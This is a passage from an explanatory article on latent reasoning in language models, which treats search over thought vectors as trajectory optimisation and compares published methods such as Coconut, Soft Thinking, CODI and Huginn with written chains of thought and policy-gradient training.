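# Latent Reasoning as Trajectory Optimisation: Searching Over Thought Vectors Instead of Written Chains of Thought

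## Reasoning as a sequence of text or a sequence of vectors

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. On problems that take several steps, such models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In latent reasoning, the network carries the intermediate steps forward as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and produces text only when it reaches the answer. Some recent methods also try to improve the sequence of vectors for each new problem, using a search procedure that scores the vectors, changes them and scores them again before the network answers. Engineers have long used a similar process, called trajectory optimisation, to plan the paths of spacecraft and robots.

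### A problem worked in text

Take a small word problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 14 pens and sells 9 pens. How many pens are left?

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Huginn, the research model built by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector learned in training that represents the token at the network's input. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. At each position, each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, from the vectors below it at that position and earlier ones. The model predicts the next token from h_t, the last layer's hidden state at the latest position.

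A matrix W turns h_t into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(next token) = softmax(W h_t)

Suppose the model has written "3 × 14 =" and only three tokens have logits high enough to matter: 6 for "42", 3 for "45" and 2 for "52" (invented numbers). The exponentials are about 403, 20 and 7, so the probabilities are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The software draws one token at random in these proportions, looks up its embedding, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Usually the model writes "3 × 14 = 42. 42 − 9 = 33" and answers 33. About one time in sixteen, the software draws a wrong number, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it. If it draws "45", for example, the model can subtract correctly, writing "45 − 9 = 36", and still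 get the wrong answer.

A written chain of thought is already a path through a space of vectors. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trajectory of embeddings, one added to the input for each token the model writes. Every point on this trajectory must be the embedding of some token, a restriction that latent reasoning removes. In Huginn, the restriction allows only 65,536 points in a space of 5,280 dimensions.

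### The same problem in vectors

Now leave out the matrix W and the random draw. In Coconut, the method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced, h_t goes straight into the next input slot, where the embedding of a token would have gone. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a general form for models of this type. In slightly altered notation it is

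h_t = F(x, z_1, …, z_t), z_(t+1) = g(h_t)

where x is the prompt, F is the network, and g either copies its input or applies a small learned transformation. Each z_t is a latent thought, and z_1 to z_T together are the latent trajectory. After T of them ordinary decoding resumes. With the pens, the question goes in, a handful of vectors follow, and the first visible token is "33".

Hao and colleagues trained their model by replacing written steps with vectors and penalising only errors in the remaining text. A vector may therefore hold whatever helps to predict that text, so z_1 and z_2 need not represent "42" and "33". A vector could hold the product, several candidate next steps at once (superposition), or nothing useful.

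*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token can carry about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 40,960, roughly 2,700 times as many. These figures measure storage capacity, not how much of it a network uses. The comparison also overstates how much of a bottleneck text is, because later positions can read vectors that the lower layers computed at earlier positions. However, only the token carries the top layer's result back to the bottom layer, where the next run can build on it. A latent thought carries that result back as a vector, without reducing it to one vocabulary entry.

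Reasoning in vectors produces less text, avoids early commitment and lets gradients pass through the reasoning steps. Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, replaced written reasoning with 64 vectors on programming problems and cut the time to the first token of the answer about 36-fold, with almost the same mean accuracy (63.6 per cent against 63.2). Overall throughput rose by only 9.2 per cent, presumably because the model still writes its answer token by token. A model reasoning in vectors need not choose between 42 and 45, because it can take as input an average of the two embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. A gradient, the list of slopes that shows how a score would change if each number moved slightly, can pass through a chain of vectors, whereas sampling a token interrupts it and requires special estimators. The disadvantages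 are that people cannot read the steps and that the steps no longer come with probabilities. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, a survey that otherwise favours such methods, accept that individual dimensions of a latent vector have no straightforward meaning for a human. Multiplying the softmax probabilities along a written chain gives the probability of the whole chain, but Hao and colleagues leave the next-token distribution undefined while their model reasons in vectors. A method that needs such probabilities has to construct them, as Grau García and colleagues do by predicting a bell curve for every number in every vector.

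### What a trajectory optimiser needs

Kelly (2017), in *An Introduction to Trajectory Optimization*, starts with a block on a frictionless track that must move one unit of distance in one unit of time, starting and ending at rest. A trajectory is the full history of the block's position, velocity and force. Infinitely many trajectories meet these requirements, and Kelly calls them feasible. An objective function determines which of them is best. If the objective is to minimise the total squared force, the best force is 6 − 12t, which starts as a hard push, weakens steadily and turns into an equally hard brake. The quantities the solver can change to find this answer are the decision variables.

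For latent thoughts the list of requirements comes to five: variables, a scoring function, a rule for changing the variables, a decoder that turns the final vectors into an answer, and a stopping rule. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, supply all five in a compact form:

- The variables are the input vectors of a few placeholder tokens that the method attaches to the prompt.
- The score is a reward for confidence, computed from how sharply the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.
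- The rule adds random noise to the vectors, measures the reward, and shifts the vectors along the noise in proportion to that reward. This is a simple policy gradient, a way of climbing towards higher reward by sampling.
- The decoder is the language model itself, which writes the answer after reading the prompt and the final vectors.
- The search stops after a fixed number of rounds.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, which makes this test-time optimisation.

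Two of the five raise problems that are easy to miss. In Kelly's problem, the engineer wants to reduce the squared force itself. For the pens, the goal is a correct answer, and if the search procedure could check that directly, there would be little left to search for. The scoring function is therefore nearly always a proxy, such as a learned energy (lower means more plausible), a reward, a likelihood or the model's own confidence. Ye and colleagues concede that confidence is an imperfect proxy for correctness. An optimiser will improve the proxy score whether or not the answer improves with it.

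Stopping requires deciding how long the trajectory should be and, only when there is a search, how many times to revise a trajectory of a given length. To set the length, Hao and colleagues tried a trained classifier that ends the latent phase and also a constant length, which worked about equally well. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) includes an end symbol in its model of trajectories, so the length T varies from problem to problem and can be zero. *LaTER* (2026) ends the latent phase when the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its spread, crosses a threshold, or when the current vector would decode to a token that marks an end.

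### Rolling forward or adjusting all points together

Control theory has two basic ways to set up the search, and both have counterparts in latent reasoning. Tedrake (2024) describes them in his MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics*. In direct shooting, the solver chooses only the controls, such as forces, and computes the states by simulating forward from the start. In direct transcription, the solver also chooses the states, and the laws of motion become constraints that tie each state to the next.

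A linear system shows what is at stake. Let the state obey x[n+1] = A x[n] + B u[n], where u is the control. Simulating forward gives

x[n] = Aⁿ x[0] + Σ A^(n−1−k) B u[k], summed over k from 0 to n−1

so an early control reaches a late state through a high power of A. If A is the single number 1.5, the effect of the first push has grown about 58-fold ten steps later. If A is 0.5, it has shrunk to about a thousandth. An optimiser that works through the rollout thus finds the early choices either wildly sensitive or almost without effect. Transcription avoids the powers altogether, because each constraint involves only neighbouring states. The price is a larger problem, with many more variables. Kelly declines to name a winner between the two approaches.

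*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation* (Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied joint adjustment to latent states that a network had learned from camera images. In one task, a robot must push a thermos with a stick. Shooting fails because the search is unlikely to sample the actions that pick up the stick. The joint method starts with a plan in which the stick flies through the air unaided, which violates the dynamics but shows where the reward is. It then tightens the dynamics constraint until each state follows from the one before.

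Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, write the constraint as a penalty on inconsistent transitions,

Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_(t+1)‖², summed over t

with the first state fixed at the start and the last at the goal. Here F is a learned simulator, s_t a state and a_t an action. The penalty is zero exactly when every state follows from its predecessor, and since no term waits for another, the computer can evaluate them all at once. Their planner succeeded up to 10 per cent more often than its rivals at less than half the computing time.

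Psenka and colleagues also ran into problems that matter for latent reasoning. Some plans went straight through walls. Worse, the optimiser could nudge a state by a tiny amount, in a direction with no physical meaning, and make the simulator predict arrival at the goal in a single move from almost anywhere. They proved that no differentiable loss can ignore the simulator's sensitivity to its input states and still have only consistent trajectories as its minimisers. They blocked the gradients through those input states anyway, and compensated with random noise, a pull towards the goal at every step and an occasional actual rollout in the simulator.

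Language models differ from robots in having no separate controls. If the network computes each latent thought deterministically, the prompt fixes z_1, then z_1 fixes z_2, and a search has nothing to vary. Something has to give. Huginn starts its computation from random noise, so Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, could sample 100 different trajectories for one problem by changing the random seed. *Latent Thought Flow* draws each z_t from a learned distribution. Or the vectors themselves can become the variables, and then the joint problem, carried over from robotics, is to minimise

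S(x, z_1, …, z_T) + λ Σ ‖z_(t+1) − g(F(x, z_1, …, z_t))‖²

where S is a score for which lower is better and λ sets the price of an inconsistent transition. Ye and colleagues in effect set λ to zero: their placeholder vectors answer to the reward alone, and no term asks whether one vector follows from another. That makes the search easy to run. It also removes the term that would resist drift, the movement of optimised vectors into regions where the decoder or the scoring function had no training, and the flaw that Psenka and colleagues found in their simulator is a fair picture of what can happen there.

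A method can update all the points together without optimising them. *MIRAGE* (2026), a method for agents that operate mobile phones, fills all its latent slots with provisional vectors, then repeatedly recomputes every slot in parallel from the previous round's values. The first slot depends only on the fixed input, so it is correct after one round. The second also depends on the first, so it is correct after two, and each further round corrects the next slot. Running as many rounds as there are slots would reproduce the serial rollout exactly, but *MIRAGE* saves time by stopping earlier and accepting errors in the later slots. The procedure uses no score to find a better trajectory and only approximates the one the model would have produced serially.

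### Positions, passes and iterations

Papers in this field use "step" to mean three different things. It can mean a position in the trajectory, the t in z_t. It can also mean a pass through a block of layers that the network uses repeatedly. Huginn, for instance, has two input layers, four repeated layers and two output layers, so 32 passes give 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. Finally, it can mean an optimisation iteration, which is one revision of the trajectory by the search rule. The notation z_t^(k), for the vector at position t after k revisions, distinguishes positions from iterations.

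The same letter can mean different things in different papers. Ye and colleagues use K for the number of vectors and T for the number of "timesteps", which are optimisation iterations. Du and colleagues use T for the number of steps, each of which is a pass, and each of their "latent thoughts" is a table with one vector for every token of the output.

| Work | Positions | Passes through a repeated block | Optimisation iterations |
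|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | latent thoughts between question and answer | none | none |
| Geiping and colleagues | ordinary tokens | r, usually 32 | none |
| Du and colleagues | L output tokens | T = 32 "thinking steps" | none; the method samples whole trajectories |
| Grau García and colleagues | K = 64 slots | R = 2 loops | none |
| Ye and colleagues | K placeholder vectors | none | T "timesteps" |
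| Psenka and colleagues | t, time in the plan | none | k |

A claim that more steps help can therefore mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Grau García and colleagues varied the number of passes in a simplified version of their model while keeping the number of slots fixed. Mean accuracy was 62.9 per cent with one pass, 63.2 with three, 61.2 with six and 61.7 with eight. The differences among one, two and three passes are too small to support much of a conclusion. The drop at six is larger, and most of it came from one family of programming problems.

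The distinction between passes and optimisation iterations is not always clear. Geiping and colleagues compare their repeated block to gradient descent, which also applies one simple operation repeatedly to a state that began as noise, and a network might learn passes that lower some quantity no one specified. But Huginn computes no explicit score between passes, so a search procedure would need its own score to choose between trajectories.

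## How models produce latent thoughts

Without a search, a model produces a latent trajectory in one forward rollout and does not revise it. The methods differ mainly in where the next vector comes from and how training shapes the information it contains.

### Feeding back the last hidden state

In Coconut, a special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, where it takes its own hidden states as inputs. A second marker switches it back to text. The model must be trained to use these inputs because it previously received only token embeddings.

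Hao and colleagues train it in stages, starting from ordinary written solutions. With the pens problem and two vectors for each written step, the stages would look like this:

- Stage 0: question, "3 × 14 = 42", "42 − 9 = 33", answer
- Stage 1: question, z_1, z_2, "42 − 9 = 33", answer
- Stage 2: question, z_1, z_2, z_3, z_4, answer

In stage 1, the error on "42 − 9 = 33" is backpropagated through z_2 and z_1, which trains the network to put information in them that makes the 42 easier to predict. Stage 2 removes that text, but the network has already learned to put something useful in the first two vectors. For school word problems, the schedule ends at six vectors, however many steps the written solution had.

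The staging was essential. On GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, a model that went straight to the last stage got 14.4 per cent right, no better than the 16.5 per cent of a model trained on questions and answers alone. Training is also slow. All the tokens of a written solution are known in advance, so the network can process every position at once, but it cannot compute z_2 until it has computed z_1. Training with n latent thoughts therefore takes n + 1 sequential passes.

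The original 2024 experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Trained with the full Coconut curriculum, GPT-2 scored 34.1 per cent on GSM8k, about twice its score without any reasoning steps, but it scored 42.9 per cent with written chains. Latent reasoning was faster, taking 0.09 seconds per problem compared with 0.26 for written chains.

Coconut did better on ProsQA, a logic test that Hao and colleagues built, scoring 97.0 per cent against 77.5 for written chains. In a typical puzzle, Tom is a "terpus", every terpus is a "brimpus" and every brimpus is a "lempus", and the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a "scrompus". Dozens of other statements lead to dead ends. When reasoning in written chains, the model often followed a wrong branch and then made up a link to get out of it. When Hao and colleagues forced Coconut to continue in text after one or two latent thoughts, its probabilities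 were spread over several branches at first and narrowed later. They interpret this as a form of breadth-first search.

Two other scores from the same experiment make the ProsQA result less impressive. Answering with no reasoning steps scored 76.7 per cent, so written chains barely helped and were a weak baseline. A model trained on the same curriculum, but with identical pause tokens in place of the vectors, scored 96.6 per cent. On GSM8k, the pause-token version scored only 24.1 per cent, so there the vectors do seem to contribute something beyond extra positions. A later section covers such tests.

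The gains also shrank in larger models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 26.0 per cent on GSM8k when answering directly and 31.7 per cent with Coconut. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 42.2 and 43.6 per cent. Hao and colleagues suggest that long pretraining on text makes the switch to reasoning in vectors harder.

### Averaging token embeddings

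In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) fed hidden states back as input to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, without any training. The model solved no problems on either a mathematics or a programming benchmark, and every attempt ran to the length limit. The researchers attribute this failure to a mismatch between the model's hidden states and its input embeddings. Small models typically use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them at the output, whereas larger models typically use two, so a large model's hidden states need not resemble the embeddings its first layer normally receives.

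Their solution is to go through the vocabulary without choosing from it. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual, and the next input is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. In one of their examples the model is working out 43 × 34 and could multiply by 4 first or by 30. Suppose it gives "4" a probability of 0.56 and "30" a probability of 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 scattered over unlikely tokens. The software keeps the top two and rescales them to 0.7 and 0.3. If the embeddings were the two-dimensional vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), then

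next input = 0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (1.4, 0.3)

These numbers are invented, but in practice Zhang and colleagues keep 10 or 15 tokens. The average always lies among the embeddings it combines, so the method searches a smaller region than Coconut can reach but stays closer to inputs the model was trained on. When the most likely token is the end-of-thinking marker, the model returns to ordinary sampling and writes its answer.

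The mathematical argument for the method is an approximation. The true probability of an answer y averages over every token t that could come next:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

Soft Thinking averages the inputs and runs the network once, whereas the formula requires running it for every t and averaging the outputs. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.9 after "4" and 0.5 after "30". The formula gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A linear network would also give 0.78 for the mixed vector, but a real network is not linear and could give a quite different value. Soft Thinking repeats this approximation at every step. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models mostly follow the most probable token in such a mixture, and that adding randomness improves results.

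The model was never trained on mixtures, so it can also start repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the latent phase once the entropy of the next-token distribution has stayed low for a set number of steps. On AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, this rule raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 73.3 to 83.3 per cent.

Across four mathematics and science benchmarks, QwQ-32B averaged 86.3 per cent with Soft Thinking and 83.8 per cent with ordinary sampled chains. Its correct solutions were 11.6 per cent shorter with Soft Thinking. Two other models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gained 1.7 and 1.1 points. The differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues report results from the best-performing stopping settings, which favours their method. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Soft Thinking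 solved 25 of them, and written chains that always took the most probable token solved 24.

### Using written chains as a guide

Coconut's curriculum gives the vectors only indirect guidance, through whatever text remains after them. Three later methods use the written chain more directly.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, have one model do each training problem twice. In the teacher run it reads the question and a written solution, followed by "The answer is:". In the student run it reads the question, produces six latent thoughts and comes to the same three words. Shen and colleagues compare the two runs at the colon, where the network is about to produce the answer and its hidden states should reflect all the reasoning so far. The training loss is

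L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_match

The first two terms penalise errors in the text of each run. The third is the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon, averaged over all layers. Its gradient changes only the student's side, so the student's hidden states move towards the teacher's.

GPT-2 trained this way scored 43.7 per cent on GSM8k, almost level with written chains at 44.1 and nearly three times as fast. Without the matching term it scored 24.5. Shen and colleagues also delete the last step of the written solution from the teacher's text. If "42 − 9 = 33" stays in, the teacher can copy 33 from it, and the teacher's hidden state at the colon need not reflect the reasoning. Accuracy fell to 31.7 per cent when they left the last step in. One weakness of the design is that the guidance comes only at the end, so the gradient for the first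 vector has to pass back through every later one. Shen and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with longer trajectories, for the same reason that early controls are hard to adjust in direct shooting.

Training can fail when latent thoughts get too little guidance. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut with one to five latent thoughts. Accuracy generally rose up to four thoughts but collapsed at five, falling as low as 12.5 per cent. In the failed models, the vectors had become nearly identical and had moved away from the region where token embeddings lie. Decoded into words, they gave mostly numbers and no plus or minus signs. Without the minus sign, a model could not finish the pens problem even if it held 42 and 9.

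Their remedy is a second network, the same size as the first, that sees a single latent thought and must write out the corresponding step:

L_step = −Σ log p(s_k | z_k), summed over the steps k

For the pens, z_1 alone must be enough to produce "3 × 14 = 42", and z_2 alone must produce "42 − 9 = 33". Two identical vectors cannot do both, so the loss makes them differ. The second network is needed only in training, so the finished model runs as fast as before. On GPT-2, adding this loss raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent, slightly above the 42.7 per cent for written chains, and training stayed stable with 8 and 16 vectors. In principle, though, the loss takes away much of the freedom Hao and colleagues deliberately gave the vectors to represent something other than the written steps.

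Kumar and colleagues use the written chain in a third way, as a path to follow. Their method, Geometric Latent Reasoning, dates from June 2026. It adds one small linear layer g that reads the current hidden state and predicts how far, and in which direction, the next input should move:

z_i = z_(i−1) + g(h_(i−1))

In training, the model learns to predict the displacement, or step, between the embeddings of two consecutive tokens in a written solution. The penalty for error is multiplied by 0.999 at each position, so after about a thousand tokens it has fallen to 37 per cent of its starting value. In use, the model takes a fixed number of these steps, often ten, and then continues in ordinary text.

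Ten vectors made the text that followed much shorter. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters needed a median of 334 steps for a correct solution, counting both vectors and tokens. The same model trained on written chains needed 1,876. Median running time fell from 45.7 seconds to 8.6. When Kumar and colleagues switched off the latent steps in the trained model, its GSM8k solutions went back to about 1,000 tokens, so the training alone does not explain the shortening.

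It is less clear that the vectors follow the path they were trained on. Kumar and colleagues matched each vector to the most similar point in a written solution and measured its cosine distance to the token embedding there, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. By the last latent step, the distance was about 0.98. Runs of 80 or 100 latent steps also lowered accuracy, which they attribute to small errors that build up when no real token corrects them. This drift occurs even though nothing is optimising the vectors.

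### Repeating a block of layers

Huginn, from Geiping and colleagues, keeps writing tokens but does more work before each one. Call its input layers P, its repeated block R and its output layers C. For a text x,

e = P(x)
s_0 = random noise
s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r
p(next token) = C(s_r)

Each s_i is a table with one vector for every token in the text. After the last pass, usually the 32nd, the network outputs one token and starts again from fresh noise.

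The loop receives the embedded text e at every pass. If it received e only at the start, the result would depend on the starting state, but Geiping and colleagues want the loop to settle on the same result whatever noise it starts from. During training, they vary the number of passes at random around an average of 32 so that the model works at many depths. To save memory, they backpropagate through only the last eight passes.

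Training a loop like this was difficult at full scale. In the first large training run, each pass made the vectors for different tokens more alike, until the model predicted the same hidden state for every token. In the second run, the block learned to ignore its incoming state, so 32 passes gave the same result as one. The third run fixed both problems with a different arrangement of normalisation layers and a much lower learning rate.

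The finished model scores zero on GSM8k with one pass and 34.8 per cent with 32 passes (42.1 per cent under more lenient marking). In both cases it sees eight worked examples and then writes a chain of thought, so the passes supplement written reasoning rather than replace it. Easier tasks need fewer passes. On a test of everyday sentence completion, accuracy levels off at about eight.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of the model that runs the middle block only once, using the same number of parameters and the same data. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model scored 9.0 per cent on GSM8k and the single-pass version scored 1.8 per cent. The looped model does far more computation for each token, so the comparison does not show that looping is the best use of that computation.

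Every pass also adds delay, and a standard implementation stores a separate set of intermediate results for each one (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Geiping and colleagues avoided much of this memory use by keeping only four sets and overwriting them in turn, without lowering performance on a conversation benchmark. More passes do not always help, and *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the scaling of such models, including newer and more capable ones, as unreliable.

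BDH-CQ, which the company Pathway released in August 2026, applies the same idea to visual puzzles. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, where each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The system has two kinds of state. A memory S takes in the example pairs one at a time, and a workspace H then works on the new grid x:

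S_t = U(S_(t−1), example t)
H_0 = E(x, S_K), H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S_K), answer = G(H_R)

Here K is the number of examples and R is the number of passes. The system's weights stay fixed while it solves a task, and it was not trained on the evaluation tasks. Earlier small recursive solvers trained on the example pairs of the tasks they were to solve, which cost more than a dollar per task. What U and F compute is a trade secret, so outsiders can test the system but cannot rebuild it.

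BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters, solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation tasks (29.5 per cent) when allowed two attempts at each. Co-authors from outside the company reproduced the score without access to the weights. Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 a task, based on 0.85 seconds of GPU time at $3 an hour, but elsewhere they give $0.00265 for a standard setting with the same score. The system is about 11 times cheaper than the low setting of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, which scores 34.2 per cent, if the first figure is used, and about three times cheaper if the second is used.

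Scores rose with more latent computation, from 21 to 27 to 29.5 per cent across three effort levels. On newly made puzzles, the system could extend a line much further than in any example. It could also sort five bars by height almost perfectly, but when its examples had at most four bars, it failed all 24 attempts to sort eight. Including one example with eight bars raised the number of correct attempts to 13.

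### Latent and written reasoning at equal size

BDH-CQ has no matching version that reasons in text, so its score cannot show whether reasoning in vectors or in words works better. The most useful experiments for comparing the two train the same base model both ways on the same problems. All figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Base model | Latent method | Task | Latent | Written |
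|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut (Hao and colleagues) | GSM8k | 34.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut (Hao and colleagues) | ProsQA | 97.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 | CODI (Shen and colleagues) | GSM8k | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut with step decoder (Wei and colleagues) | GSM8k | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | CODI with step decoder (Wei and colleagues) | GSM8k | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | CODI with step decoder (Wei and colleagues) | GSM8k | 62.3 | 71.5 |
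| Llama, 8 billion | CODI with step decoder (Wei and colleagues) | GSM8k | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | CODI with step decoder (Wei and colleagues) | three other arithmetic sets | 65.2 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Geometric Latent Reasoning (Kumar and colleagues) | MATH500, at most 2,048 steps | 67.8 | 47.2 |

On grade-school word problems, latent reasoning matches written chains of thought in the smallest model but trails by seven to nine points at 3 and 8 billion parameters. In Wei and colleagues' results, the gap is wider at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, although they describe their method as closing the gap on larger models. Latent reasoning's advantage on the other arithmetic sets comes mostly from SVAMP, a collection of very simple problems, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.4 per cent with vectors and 73.1 with text. On a version of GSM8k with larger numbers,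 written chains scored slightly higher. A handful of vectors may be enough for one or two operations but start to lose information on longer calculations.

The written chains in most of these comparisons are also short. Each solution in the training data contains only equations, about 27 tokens in all, whereas QwQ-32B solves 97 per cent of GSM8k problems and writes around 1,500 tokens for each. Latent reasoning has therefore matched a rather weak form of written reasoning.

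The last row has the opposite problem, because its written chains are long and many hit the limit before reaching an answer. Kumar and colleagues report that with limits of 2,048 steps on GSM8k and 4,096 on MATH500, written chains recovered and often outperformed latent reasoning in their two smaller models. A model trained to write short solutions would be a stronger baseline under a tight limit.

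A model that samples written chains of thought can also solve a problem several times and take the most common answer, an advantage that single-run scores don't measure. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that CODI is deterministic, so a second attempt produces the same six vectors and the same answer.

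## Why a written chain of thought is hard to optimise

Sampling several written solutions and voting on the answer does not change any of the solutions. To improve one, an optimiser has to work out which words to change, and the text contains very little information to guide that choice.

### A large space without slopes

The number of possible chains does not by itself make written reasoning harder to optimise than vectors. A chain of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000^100 forms, or about 10^470, which is too many to search exhaustively. Most of them are gibberish, to which a trained model gives almost no probability. A single hidden state of 40,960 bits has even more possible values, about 10^12,330.

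The more important difference is that a score has slopes in a space of vectors, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them. Written tokens have no such slopes, because a program can't move part of the way from "45" to "42". To find the best one-token change to a 100-token chain by trial, it would have to score 49,999 replacements for each token, or almost five million edited chains. Even the best one-token change may not fix the chain. The faulty pens solution "3 × 14 = 45. 45 − 9 = 36" needs three changes, and correcting only the first 45 makes the text contradict itself without fixing the answer.

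Working with logits instead of tokens does not help by itself. In the pens example, the logits were 6 for "42" and 3 for "45". If the software always takes the highest logit, raising the 3 to 3.01 does not change the text, so any score computed from the text has a slope of zero. The slope stays at zero until the logit for "45" passes 6, when the output switches to "45". Drawing tokens at random has much the same problem, because a tiny change in the probabilities rarely changes which token is drawn.

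### Estimating a gradient from samples

A single drawn chain changes abruptly, but the average reward over all possible chains changes smoothly, because their probabilities do. Let θ stand for whatever the optimiser may adjust, either logits or the model's weights, and let R(x, y) be the reward for chain y on problem x. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y | x) R(x, y), summed over all chains y

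Only the probabilities depend on θ. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇J = Σ p_θ(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log p_θ(y | x)

This is an average over the chains the model would write, so N sampled chains give an estimate of it:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ (R(x, y_i) − b) ∇log p_θ(y_i | x)

This is REINFORCE, the basic form of the policy gradient. The baseline b, often the average reward, makes the estimate less noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the formula to language models by treating a whole written answer as one trajectory, whose log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The calculation doesn't differentiate R, so a program that marks answers right or wrong can supply the reward.

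In the pens example, suppose the model draws "42" (probability 0.936), then answers correctly and receives a reward of 1, with b set to zero. The gradient of log p is +0.064 for the logit of "42", −0.047 for "45" and −0.017 for "52". The update therefore makes "42" slightly more likely and the other two slightly less likely.

The gradient is hard to estimate when success is rare. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, the chance that eight samples all fail is 0.99^8, or about 92 per cent. Every reward is then zero, so the baseline and the estimated gradient are zero too. It takes 69 samples to have an even chance of at least one success.

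Most current training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability that a group of G samples provides no signal as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the success rate. The first term covers groups in which every sample succeeds, which also leaves nothing to compare. With 16 samples, the group size in their main experiments, and a success rate of 1 per cent, the figure is still 85 per cent. They also show that the size of the average gradient cannot exceed a constant times √(p(1 − p)). At 1 per cent this ceiling is a fifth of its height at 50 per cent, so even an unlimited number of samples would reveal only a weak slope.

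Groups without any signal are common. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that the rewards gave the model nothing to learn from in 74 per cent of groups during training on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, with four attempts at each.

A strict right-or-wrong reward has another drawback when the search is on a single problem, because the first success ends the search and leaves no later attempts for it to improve. The estimator is more useful in training, where a success on one problem can help with others, or with a graded score that separates bad failures from near misses. Graded scores usually come from another trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that optimising them directly can amplify that model's biases instead of improving the reasoning. The estimator also works on vectors. LatentSeek uses it to adjust latent vectors for one problem, and Latent-GRPO uses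 it to train a model.

### Credit, commitment and wording

A reward given only at the end of a chain does not identify which tokens were responsible for the result. Suppose one sample solves the pens problem and another reads "3 × 14 = 45. 45 − 9 = 36". GRPO lowers the probability of every token in the failed chain by the same rule, including those in the correct subtraction. These misplaced penalties tend to average out over many samples, because correct subtractions also appear in successful chains, but test-time search is meant to avoid drawing many samples.

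*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, describes a more precise method called VinePPO. It stops at a token, has the model write several new endings from there, and averages their rewards to estimate how promising the chain was at that point. The difference between this estimate and the chain's actual reward gives each token its own signal. Writing eight endings at each of 100 tokens requires 800 extra completions for one chain.

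The most important tokens often come early. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model and identified the 1 per cent of tokens in each response on which the two disagreed most. These tokens clustered about 5 per cent of the way through the response, where a model typically chooses its approach, and their frequency fell to near the background level by 20 per cent. In ordinary decoding, the model cannot go back and change those tokens when the approach fails.

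A model can still notice a mistake and correct it in later text. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step usually goes with a wrong final answer, but a hard problem could cause both. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 33.5 per cent of early errors carried through to the answer, compared with 22.5 per cent of late errors. In the other cases, the model corrected or bypassed the error. Position explains only part of this difference. Among chains with three or four steps left, late errors carried through about as often as early ones, and task difficulty mattered more.

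Text can also express one idea in many ways. "3 × 14 = 42", "14 × 3 = 42" and "three boxes of 14 make 42" are different chains that express the same calculation. A search that treats them as different can use much of its budget on rewordings of a plan it has already tried.

### Borrowing a slope

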